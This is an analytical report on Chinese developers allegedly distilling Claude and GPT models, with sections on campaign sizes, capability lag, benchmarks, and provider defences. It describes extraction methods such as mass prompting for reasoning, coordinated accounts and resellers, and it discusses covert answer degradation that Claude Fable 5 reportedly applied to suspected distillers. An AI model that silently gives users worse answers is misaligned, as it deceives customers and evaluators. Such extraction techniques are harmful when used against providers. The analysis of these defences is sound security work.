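### DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges and the published experiments

DeepSeek's February count is tiny next to Alibaba's, but it is large by the standards of distillation research:

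| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| Selected Gemini traces in *s1* | 1,000 |
| ChatGPT trivia answers in the 2023 imitation study | 6,000 |
| Software jobs in *SWE-Next* | 3,700 jobs, at most 148,000 exchanges |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| R1 outputs that DeepSeek used to train smaller models | 800,000 |
| Examples used to fine-tune V3 | 1.5 million |

A student model could learn a narrow skill from 150,000 exchanges. At 40 exchanges per job, they would cover about 3,750 software jobs, close to the number in *SWE-Next*. At one exchange per math problem, they would produce 150 times as many traces as the *s1* experiment used.

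*s1* doesn't show how much DeepSeek's models improved, because its traces were carefully selected and its student had more to learn than a DeepSeek model that already reasons well. DeepSeek also spread its requests across several uses. Claude's grades would have been useful as rewards, but the 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the 264,000 judgments that DeepSeek collected from V3 to train R1's helpfulness scorer.

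Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges took place, so they can't be tied to V3 or R1. The earliest Claude model on the security agencies' list for DeepSeek came out after R1, so later DeepSeek models are more likely to have benefited.

The July count of 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks is about 80 times the number Anthropic reported in February. Even if nine in ten were relayed customer requests that nobody saved, 1.2 million would remain, nearly as many as the examples used to fine-tune V3. That would be enough for a substantial post-training data set for those later models, whether or not DeepSeek used the exchanges that way.

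Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. It has not published the experiments behind either claim. It is unclear how strong the first claim is, because the campaigns range from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges. Gains from fewer than 400,000 would fit the published experiments, while gains from 100 million would be unsurprising. The second claim matches OpenAI's concern about cyber skills, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing the student model, the data and the size of the effect.

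## How much of the Chinese developers' progress came from distillation?

Anthropic's counts indicate how much text Chinese developers may have collected from Claude, but not how much that text improved their models. Only the developers could measure the improvement, by retraining their models without the outputs of American models. Everyone else relies on indirect evidence, and their conclusions differ widely.

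### The competing claims

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' model development. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort more than of results. A company that sends millions of requests presumably thinks the answers are useful, but each answer costs only cents, so the company could collect a great many without depending on them. The agencies also say distillation gives the companies much shorter development times and lower costs, but they don't estimate either saving.

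They also say DeepSeek distilled all twelve models on their list by mid-2025, but three of those models came out that August and September. The error makes the causal claim harder to take on trust, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In the same article, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave figures. Each side also had a reason to favor its account, since the US government was threatening sanctions at the time and people close to the developers would prefer to credit the engineers.

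Helen Toner's view is closer to that of the developers' associates. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called it unlikely that distillation was the sole or even the primary factor, and said several other factors were at least as important. Her main argument is that developers need algorithms, data and computing hardware to build models, and distillation mostly supplies data. Know-how also spreads in other ways, such as when researchers change employers, and a valuable training secret may be short enough to state in one sentence. Hackers stole information about OpenAI's methods in 2023, and in April 2026 others took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Toner does not claim that Chinese developers received any of the stolen material, but any that did could have gained from it without querying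 a model.

Anthropic has reported most of its exchanges since she testified. Those reports strengthen the case that distillation matters, but they don't affect her point about the other inputs.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model) and denied that the gains came from distillation, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. K3 also has 2.8 trillion weights, up from one trillion in the models from K2 to K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Models with more weights generally perform better if their developers train them on enough text.

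The security agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on June 9, 2026, and Artificial Analysis was describing K3 by July 17. Unless Moonshot had access earlier, it had little more than five weeks to collect answers, train on them and prepare the release. That is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning, but not for pretraining a model of that size on new data. Fable's answers may therefore have improved particular skills in a model whose general ability came from other sources, possibly including earlier distillation from other models. If so, Moonshot's denial and the agencies' use of the word "core" are both too strong.

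### The documents Reuters reviewed

Reuters reported on November 17, 2026 that distillation had spread from university experiments into mainstream industry, where companies write software to automate it and specialist workers prepare the training material. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

Some papers describe the process in detail. The Shanghai Jiao Tong group built its bilingual training set by selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and translating them with GPT-4o mini. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported training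 a smaller model to divide programming problems among several AI agents, using plans written by GPT-4o.

The Alibaba paper is good evidence of commercial use, because the company's own researchers wrote it. But they trained smaller models, using teacher models that were no longer OpenAI's best. A company has little reason to publish how it trains its flagship, especially if the method breaks a supplier's terms, so the documents may understate what the leading developers do. Reuters doesn't explain how it chose the 300 documents. They can show that the practice is widespread and how people carry it out, but not what share of Chinese AI development depends on it.

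Some of the spread of distillation also has little to do with catching up with American models. Eight Chinese government agencies encouraged it in a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing, because smaller models are cheaper to run in factories. The package doesn't call for using American models as teachers, and a manufacturer can distill a Chinese model for its production line.

### What the capability lag can show

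Capability lag is the time one developer takes to reach a level of performance that another has already reached. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag between the best open-weight and closed models at roughly four to eight months, which is a similar comparison because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. More recently, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, reached the level of an earlier proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That result covers only one model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, so it doesn't prove that the average lag has halved.

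Copying would produce a short, steady lag. A developer can't distill a model until somebody can query it. Collecting answers, training on them, testing the result and releasing it could then easily take three to six months. If American companies release better models faster, the copies improve faster too, and the lag stays about the same.

Independent work can produce the same pattern. Suppose progress depends on effective computing power, which counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, and both multiply theirs by G every year, then:

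lag in years = log R / log G

With R = 4 and G = 10, the lag is 0.60 years, or about seven months. It stays the same as long as the ratio between the leader and the follower doesn't change, even if the follower never sees the leader's outputs. These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula leaves out other ways the follower saves time, such as reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, and avoiding approaches that failed for others. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that long reasoning worked, DeepSeek knew the goal was achievable.

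The average lag since 2023 doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. The agencies date the organized campaigns from late 2024, so a better test would be whether the lag then shrank by more than the earlier trend predicted. Even if it did, some of the change could be due to Chinese developers getting better at reinforcement learning over the same period.

Measuring the gap in points instead of months has its own problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, but notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. On April 30, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models three to six points behind the leading closed ones on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Six months later, Artificial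 Analysis changed the tests, and the gap grew.

### The fall on the new index

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the score. The leading American models kept their scores or gained, and the Chinese models fell:

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
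| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 32 | −7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 44 | 32 | −12 |

The scores for Kimi and GLM on the older version come from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and the announcement of version 4.3. VentureBeat reported DeepSeek's score of 39 in September. DeepSeek's two scores are less comparable than the others because its version 5 score is for an October update of the model. Flash is also one of DeepSeek's smaller models, so its distance from Opus is weak evidence of the best that DeepSeek can do.

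The evidence does not fit well with the idea that Chinese models look good only on public tests, which developers can train for, and that private tests revealed how shallow the copied skills are. Private tests already made up 45 percent of version 4.3, so the increase to 60 percent was smaller than it sounds. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models is also widest on two tests that are not private. These are HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model carries out scientific research tasks on a computer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives weights for five tests with private material that add up to exactly 60 percent without either of them.

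With the published weights, the two public tests add this much to Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro:

HLE-Diamond: 0.10 × (68 − 37) = 3.1 points
Terminal-Bench-Science: 0.15 × (59 − 34) = 3.75 points

That is almost seven of the 12 points, from tests that make up a quarter of the index. The private physics test, on which Opus scored 61 percent and Kimi 45 percent, adds only 1.6 points.

Something other than secrecy must therefore explain much of the fall. Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so developers had little chance to prepare for it even though its tasks are public. Half of the HLE-Diamond questions test knowledge, which a model mostly acquires in pretraining, where American companies have more computing power. Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests on which the Chinese models may have done relatively well. Extra computation raises scores more on version 5 than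 it did on version 4.3, and the best American scores are expensive. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting, which costs $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, which costs $0.98.

Distillation could be part of the explanation too. In the 2023 imitation experiments, student models picked up the narrow skill they practised but little general knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro is similarly uneven. It is weak on HLE-Diamond but has the highest score of any model, 67 percent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software engineering and similar computer tasks. Moonshot allegedly collected Claude's work on such tasks. But heavy reinforcement learning on coding problems would produce the same unevenness, and imitation alone would be unlikely to take Kimi past every American model that could have taught it. Moonshot must have added something of its own, perhaps by training further after fine-tuning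 on a teacher's work or by keeping only the best answers from several teachers.

### The delays of autumn 2026

A sudden loss of access gives better evidence than test scores about whether distillation caused the developers' progress. On October 12, Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI strengthened its protections in November. If Chinese developers relied mainly on distillation, their releases should have slowed soon afterwards.

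Reuters reported on November 26 that better safeguards against distillation had slowed some Chinese developers. Two people told the agency that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so, and one of them said the safeguards were partly to blame (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). None of the four companies immediately responded to Reuters.

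Another US rule took effect in the same weeks. Since November 19, data centres outside China have needed a US licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Some forecasts in the same reports concern only this rule, not distillation. One is that Moonshot might delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, to around mid-2027 and double the interval between its major releases from six months to a year, but only if it lost all of its overseas computing. Another is a warning that the rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027.

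The rule is unlikely to have caused the delay Z.ai already had. It took effect late in the month when GLM-5.5 was due, and US Commerce Department guidance published on December 1 gave some operators until February 17, 2027, to obtain permission. Z.ai also has its own partly operational data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Before the rule, Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, according to The Business Times. Safeguards might therefore explain a delay of around a month, and Reuters's source blamed them for only part of it.

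GLM-5.5 could easily have been late for other reasons. It has about three trillion weights, four times as many as the 750-billion-weight model that Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on, and training a model that large often goes wrong. Someone at a delayed company might also rather blame American safeguards than a failed training run.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the safeguards should soon affect post-training for the smaller releases between flagships, while the computing rule should mainly affect the large pretraining runs that flagships require. Z.ai made one of these smaller releases, GLM-5.4, on November 23, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. That claim comes from the company alone, but the release shows Z.ai could still improve an existing model. It may have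 done so partly with outputs it had collected from Claude in June and July.

Researchers in China gave the technology outlet 36Kr a gloomier picture. One, at a large Chinese technology company, said that useful data which once took a single attempt might now take ten, and that the team then had to filter and clean it. That would be a 90 percent cut in useful data per attempt, which matches the low end of Anthropic's estimate, although the researcher may have had Anthropic's figure in mind. Someone who works in the AI data business thought the effect might exceed that of the chip restrictions. According to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), 36Kr's article has since disappeared from the web.

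All of these accounts come from unnamed people, and there is no control group for the autumn because the safeguards applied to every developer at once. A sudden cut-off exaggerates the long-term value of distillation, because a team that loses a data source in the middle of a project suffers more than one that never planned to use it. But developers still had the data they had collected earlier, which would hide part of the loss for a while, and Moonshot's switch to new teacher models would hide more of it. That switch also suggests that Moonshot thinks distillation is worth the trouble, since it would be unlikely to seek out Gemini's answers if it had gained nothing from Claude's.

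### An estimate by training stage

Deliberate distillation probably contributed at most a few percent of what the models gained in pretraining. Even by the highest estimate, Alibaba's campaign produced a tenth as much text as V3's pretraining used, and the other campaigns were much smaller.

Fine-tuning is where a teacher's answers help most. DeepSeek's AIME scores give rough limits for mathematics, one from the Qwen student that learned from R1's outputs and one from the much larger V3-Base, which became R1. Suppose a foreign teacher had supplied everything that reinforcement learning alone did not. Its share would be the final score's lead over reinforcement learning alone, divided by the total gain:

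Qwen 32B: (72.6 − 47.0) / (72.6 − 26.7) = 56 percent
V3-Base: (79.8 − 77.9) / (79.8 − 15.6) = 3 percent

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.5 are larger than V3, which suggests that distillation's share of their progress is near the low end. But reinforcement learning at that scale takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese developers are short of it. They can save some by training on a teacher model's solutions, so the true share is probably well above 3 percent. A reasonable guess for mathematics and coding is 10 to 40 percent.

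Distillation's share of the progress may be higher for skills that no program can score, such as legal writing, customer service and open-ended agent work. Without a teacher model, a developer has to pay experts for examples. Unwire.hk quoted an X user who wrote that Chinese companies pay so little for expert data that many mathematicians sell their data to American firms instead. Distillation could account for half or more of the improvement in these skills, but nobody has published an experiment that measures it.

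In reinforcement learning, the teacher probably contributes less, because a Chinese developer can use its own model as a grader, as DeepSeek did with V3. Further training can also shrink the advantage of learning from a teacher's reasoning. In the OpenAI study of cyber skills, a student trained on the teacher's exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning than one trained only on what ordinary users see. After more training, the first student was ahead only at the highest computing budget tested, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Both students had learned from the teacher's answers, so the study doesn't measure how much of the total gain came from distillation.

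These shares suggest that calling distillation "the main reason" for Chinese models' overall progress is too strong, since general ability depends so much on computing power and pretraining. The claim may be right for particular skills, such as agent work.

A rough conversion into time assumes that post-training takes half of a six-month release cycle and that the share of the gain equals the share of the time saved. The limits of 3 and 56 percent then correspond to about three days and seven weeks per release. Z.ai's delay of about a month falls within that range. If American developers kept their pace, a Chinese developer that lost a month on each of three releases would end up three months further behind, which would roughly double Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days.

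## Can a provider reduce leakage and keep its API open?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the answers that distillers want, and most of their customers are honest. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that several large AI developers set up. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) describes five ways to extract a model's abilities, including asking for worked reasoning and having the model grade another model's output. All five also have benign uses, so any defence short of closing the API will let some distillers through and inconvenience some honest customers.

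### Identity checks

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often used those routes. Students and two-person companies also use them, and the extra paperwork burdens them more than it burdens a large firm that already has a contract.

An identity check verifies who holds the account, but someone else may be sending the requests. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several kinds of company that stand between the provider and the people sending requests. Routing services give customers many models through one connection and present their own credentials to the provider. Cloud platforms run the models for their own customers, and Amazon promises its customers that it will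 not share their requests and answers with the model's developer. Some businesses presumably buy through Amazon for that reason. Unauthorized resellers deliberately hide their customers.

### Volume limits and comparing accounts

The security agencies' September advisory tells providers to limit request rates and watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, according to SecureWorld. These measures should catch a careless distiller. But the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000). A programmer whose agent takes 40 steps per job would exceed that on the seventeenth job. The July burst that OpenAI reported averaged four requests per user. A cap low enough to stop the February campaigns or the July burst would make the API useless to ordinary customers. No practical cap would prevent somebody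 from collecting 1,000 worked solutions, which was enough in the *s1* experiment to raise a student model's competition score by 23 points.

Providers look for distillation by comparing accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are a strong sign of distillation. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times.

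This kind of matching requires the provider to analyse everyone's behaviour to find a few offenders. It can also mistake a company for a distillation campaign because its employees all use the same template. Resellers make it less reliable by mixing distillation with other customers' requests. CNAS points out that intermediaries can obscure a customer's identity, network address and pattern of use, but the text of the request still has to reach the model. The text is therefore the provider's most reliable evidence.

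### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program, usually a small model, that estimates whether a request belongs to a certain category. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In such designs, a first stage that needs little compute usually screens all the traffic, and a more thorough second stage examines what the first flags.

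Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, but the share of blocked requests that are honest also depends on how rare distillation is. Suppose one request in a thousand is a distillation attempt, and the classifier catches 95 percent of those and flags 0.1 percent of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 950 and wrongly block 999.

If the errors fell evenly on all requests, about 4 percent of 40-step agent jobs would run into at least one. But they probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles distillation, such as those who write tests for AI models. Most customers would never notice the classifier, while a few would run into it repeatedly. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude wrote no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses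 copieurs*. The charge makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive, but honest customers also pay it when the classifier blocks them by mistake.

### Sharing signals between companies

A distiller can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and each company then sees only part of the campaign. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI passed its July findings to other developers, according to *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026).

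Two legal doubts slow this exchange in the United States, according to CNAS. Antitrust law makes competitors cautious about cooperating, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. CNAS proposes that companies share hashes of suspicious requests. A hash is a short code calculated from a text that lets two companies discover they hold the same text without showing it to each other. Technology companies already identify copies of terrorist material this way. Distillation requests vary more than copies of a video, so the companies would need a type of hash that gives similar texts similar codes.

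Sharing would also spread mistakes. A customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several at once, unless each company checked the evidence independently. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is also incomplete. xAI, which develops Grok, did not belong when CNAS wrote in June. MeriTalk reported that the security agencies also called for information sharing, but SecureWorld notes that they did not specify who should organize it or what legal protection the companies would have. The White House had promised in its April memo to help with coordination, but Lawfare doubted that this plan would worry Chinese developers much.

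### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic concentrates on protecting Claude's reasoning traces, which it considers the most valuable training data. According to Clubic, it now restricts them more strictly to the conversation and account that produced them, which forced several developers to change their software. When a provider hides the reasoning, customers also cannot see where the model went wrong.

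Hiding reasoning traces reduces leakage, but customers still receive a lot of useful material, including final answers, the grades the model gives and every action an agent takes on their computers. Even summaries of the reasoning helped small student models.

### Writing answers that teach less

A provider could also change the text itself. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a way to choose a teacher's tokens so that a student learns less from them. The provider does not know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It also makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts the weights by a small amount ε in the direction that makes the copy worse at, say, mathematics. For each possible next token, the software compares the two:

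Δ(token) = [log p_worse(token) − log p_proxy(token)] / ε

A positive Δ means that the worse copy is more likely to write this token, so training on the token should push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher then chooses its next token using adjusted scores, which the software converts back into probabilities:

score(token) = log p_teacher(token) / τ + λ Δ(token)

τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the effect. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally. If τ is 1 and the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, λΔ values of 0, 0.5 and 1 change them to 44, 36 and 20 percent. But if the teacher gives one token a probability of 99 percent, a bonus of 1 raises the only alternative from 1 percent to just 2.7 percent. The method should therefore have most effect where several continuations are acceptable, and much less in code or arithmetic, where often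 only one is right.

Tests of the method used mathematics problems and small open models, with a student from a different family than the proxy. At about the same teacher accuracy, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary ones. A higher λ hurt the students more, but it also reduced the teacher's accuracy somewhat, so honest customers would get worse answers too. The provider also has to run two extra models for every token it sells.

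It is unclear how well this method would work for commercial APIs. The experiments altered visible reasoning traces, which the leading American providers already hide. Those providers would have to alter final answers instead, where customers would notice a mistake immediately. The method is useless for grades, because the only way to make a one-word verdict less instructive is to make it wrong.

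### Marking answers to identify a student later

Another approach accepts the leak but tries to prove it afterwards. In a common form of watermarking, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" group and the rest, and makes green tokens slightly more probable. A reader does not notice. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and calculate how surprising the count is:

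z = (G − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If γ is a quarter, 10,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 43. A count of 2,700 gives z = 4.6, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in about two of every million such texts.

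A student that trains on marked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens, so the provider can test the student's own writing for it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) could detect this training with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the mark. In a fine-tuning set the size of V3's, which had 1.5 million examples, 5 percent would be 75,000 examples if all were of similar length. That is half the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

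A provider that uses the same watermark for everyone can't distinguish distillation from contamination, because answers that customers post on the web carry the mark too. A different key for each account would solve this, but a provider that tests thousands of keys needs stronger evidence for any one match. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but had not released it, so the answers in the original dispute with DeepSeek presumably carry no mark.

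### Lowering quality in secret

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system changed Claude's answers if it suspected distillation, without telling the customer. The launch announcement named distillation as one of three areas with new safeguards, alongside cybersecurity and biology and chemistry, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort evaluations and their own work on models. Anthropic apologized within days and said it would now visibly send such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026). WinBuzzer noted that distillers can probe a visible safeguard more easily, and that it may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve.

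Three months later, the security agencies advised providers to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, with shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. According to CyberInsider, this advice applies when the provider is highly confident in its suspicion. The agencies made an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom providers should inform.

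There is a good case for secretly giving distillers plausible but shallow answers, which they will pay for and train on. If the provider refuses instead, they know to try again somewhere else.

Silently giving suspected distillers worse answers can also affect the 999 honest requests in the earlier example. Customers can complain about a visible block, but those who unknowingly get worse answers will probably conclude that the model is bad or rely on a bad answer. Unrelated customers of a reseller would get worse answers too, since their requests go through the same accounts as the distiller's. The exception for evaluators works only if the provider knows who they are, and evaluators who want to see what ordinary customers get have good reason not to identify themselves. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, legitimate heavy users may wonder whether their own answers are affected.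 Distillers can also read the advisory and will check their answers for signs of this.

Applying the measure only to high-confidence cases would reduce the errors, but it would miss the best-disguised distillers, and in clear cases the provider could close the account instead. For doubtful cases, Anthropic's visible switch to a weaker model seems the better default because customers can dispute it.

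### What Anthropic measured in October

On October 12, Anthropic said that "early evidence" suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. It also said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. These are probably the same result, since a tenfold reduction is 90 percent and a hundredfold reduction is 99 percent. Anthropic credits the classifier, the limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

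The result is impressive if it holds, but it comes from Anthropic's internal evaluation, and Anthropic says it does not know how long the defences will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic. The result also covers only reasoning text, so a distiller who got 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens might still be collecting as many final answers, grades and agent actions as before.

Cutting a student model's training data by 99 percent can reduce what it learns by much less. In the *s1* experiment, researchers cut the training set by 98 percent, from 59,000 traces to 1,000. The student kept 88 percent of its improvement when they chose the 1,000 carefully and 38 percent when they picked them at random. Small students learning competition mathematics are an imperfect guide to Alibaba's models, but the returns from more data probably diminish there too. One percent of the 151 million exchanges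 that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is still about 1.5 million, the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3.

Anthropic can also count only the collection it detects. If distillers took 100 units that it detected and 20 that it missed before the change, then 5 that it detected and 20 that it missed afterwards, the real reduction would be 79 percent. Anthropic would report 95 percent. The error would be larger if some of the collection moved to accounts Anthropic wasn't watching. Purchases of other people's conversations, which Anthropic says SenseTime made, would not appear in the figure.

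The safeguards also cost Anthropic money. According to The Tribune, the company says it gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At the $25 per million tokens it charged for Opus 4.5's output, a trillion tokens would be worth $25 million, and less if much of the traffic was input. Helen Toner warned the senators about lost business and diverted effort. The larger losses may be ones Anthropic has not counted, such as honest customers who leave after too many wrong refusals, or engineers who work on classifiers instead of improving the model.

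### The reported move to GPT-6 Astra

On October 28, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. The models were an update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released on October 17, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the following week. According to IBTimes UK, The Information's sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies toward OpenAI, which had looser defences.

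The claim comes from unnamed people "with direct knowledge" of the matter. Many outlets repeated it, but all of them cited The Information, and none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters. The claim is possible given the dates, since OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, which left DeepSeek about six weeks to collect answers and fine-tune on them.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's safeguards caused the move. Distillers go after the newest models anyway, as MiniMax allegedly did within 24 hours of a new Claude release. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI dates the campaign it linked to Moonshot to July 1, months before Anthropic announced its results. But Anthropic introduced its safeguards gradually and was already charging for blocked requests in September, so they may well have affected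 the distillers before the announcement.

If the report is right, a defence that only one provider adopts mainly protects that provider. Astra is only a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the newest version of Artificial Analysis's index, so a distiller who had to switch would have lost very little teacher quality. Anthropic could have cut the collection from Claude by 99 percent without much reducing what DeepSeek and Moonshot learned from American models overall. Switching probably takes a distiller some time, and the new teacher may be worse, but the loss becomes large only when every provider of a comparable model has similar defences.

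Anthropic says it needs other developers and the cloud platforms to cooperate. Their incentives differ, because a developer that stops a distiller holds back a competitor, while a cloud platform profits from offering as many models as possible. CNAS points out that several American platforms also sell access to the open models of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Those open models limit what even a united defence could achieve. Once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model's answers and published the resulting weights, any other developer can distill the published model on its own computers, where no provider can detect or limit the distillation.

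## Was it unlawful, and who could enforce a ban?

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters noted in an article The Straits Times carried in November. A case against DeepSeek would have to concern how it obtained OpenAI's outputs or what it had agreed not to do with them. The main theories under American law are breach of contract, copyright, trade secrecy and unauthorized computer access. Breach of contract fits the alleged conduct best, but a company in China can easily escape such a claim.

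### Breach of contract

Anyone who opens an OpenAI account accepts terms that forbid using the outputs to develop competing models. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) considers contract law more promising than any intellectual-property claim. It quotes a clause against extracting output "automatically or programmatically", but that clause comes from OpenAI's general terms of use and suits the API badly, since customers use an API by writing programs. The ban on developing competing models fits API use better.

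OpenAI would have to prove that DeepSeek held the accounts, that it used the answers to develop a competing model, and that OpenAI lost money as a result. A court could order DeepSeek to hand over its training data, which would settle whether it used the answers, but a company in China might ignore the order and lose by default. The loss is also hard to calculate. If DeepSeek used a few thousand samples, as Mahmood estimates, the answers would have cost around $100 at GPT-4o's price, and DeepSeek presumably paid. OpenAI's real loss would be the customers who left for R1, and it would have to show that they left because of those answers and not because R1 was free.

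A contract binds only those who accepted it. If a DeepSeek employee buys access through a reseller, OpenAI's customer is the reseller. SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. A developer who distills R1's published weights needs no contract with OpenAI.

A court might also refuse to enforce the clause. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against a company that copied public posts, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright in text that belonged to its users. DeepSeek could argue something similar, since OpenAI's customers own their outputs. But OpenAI has a stronger case than X did, because it sends its answers only to people who have accepted its terms.

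### Copyright, and OpenAI's own training data

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author and that writing a prompt is not enough. People can still own their edits to an output, or any of their own protected material that is recognisable in it. Both exceptions favour the customer, as do OpenAI's terms, so if DeepSeek's staff held the accounts, they probably have a better claim to the answers than OpenAI does. Lawyers at Winston & Strawn thought that new legislation might be necessary and that OpenAI was unlikely to have patents covering model outputs alone.

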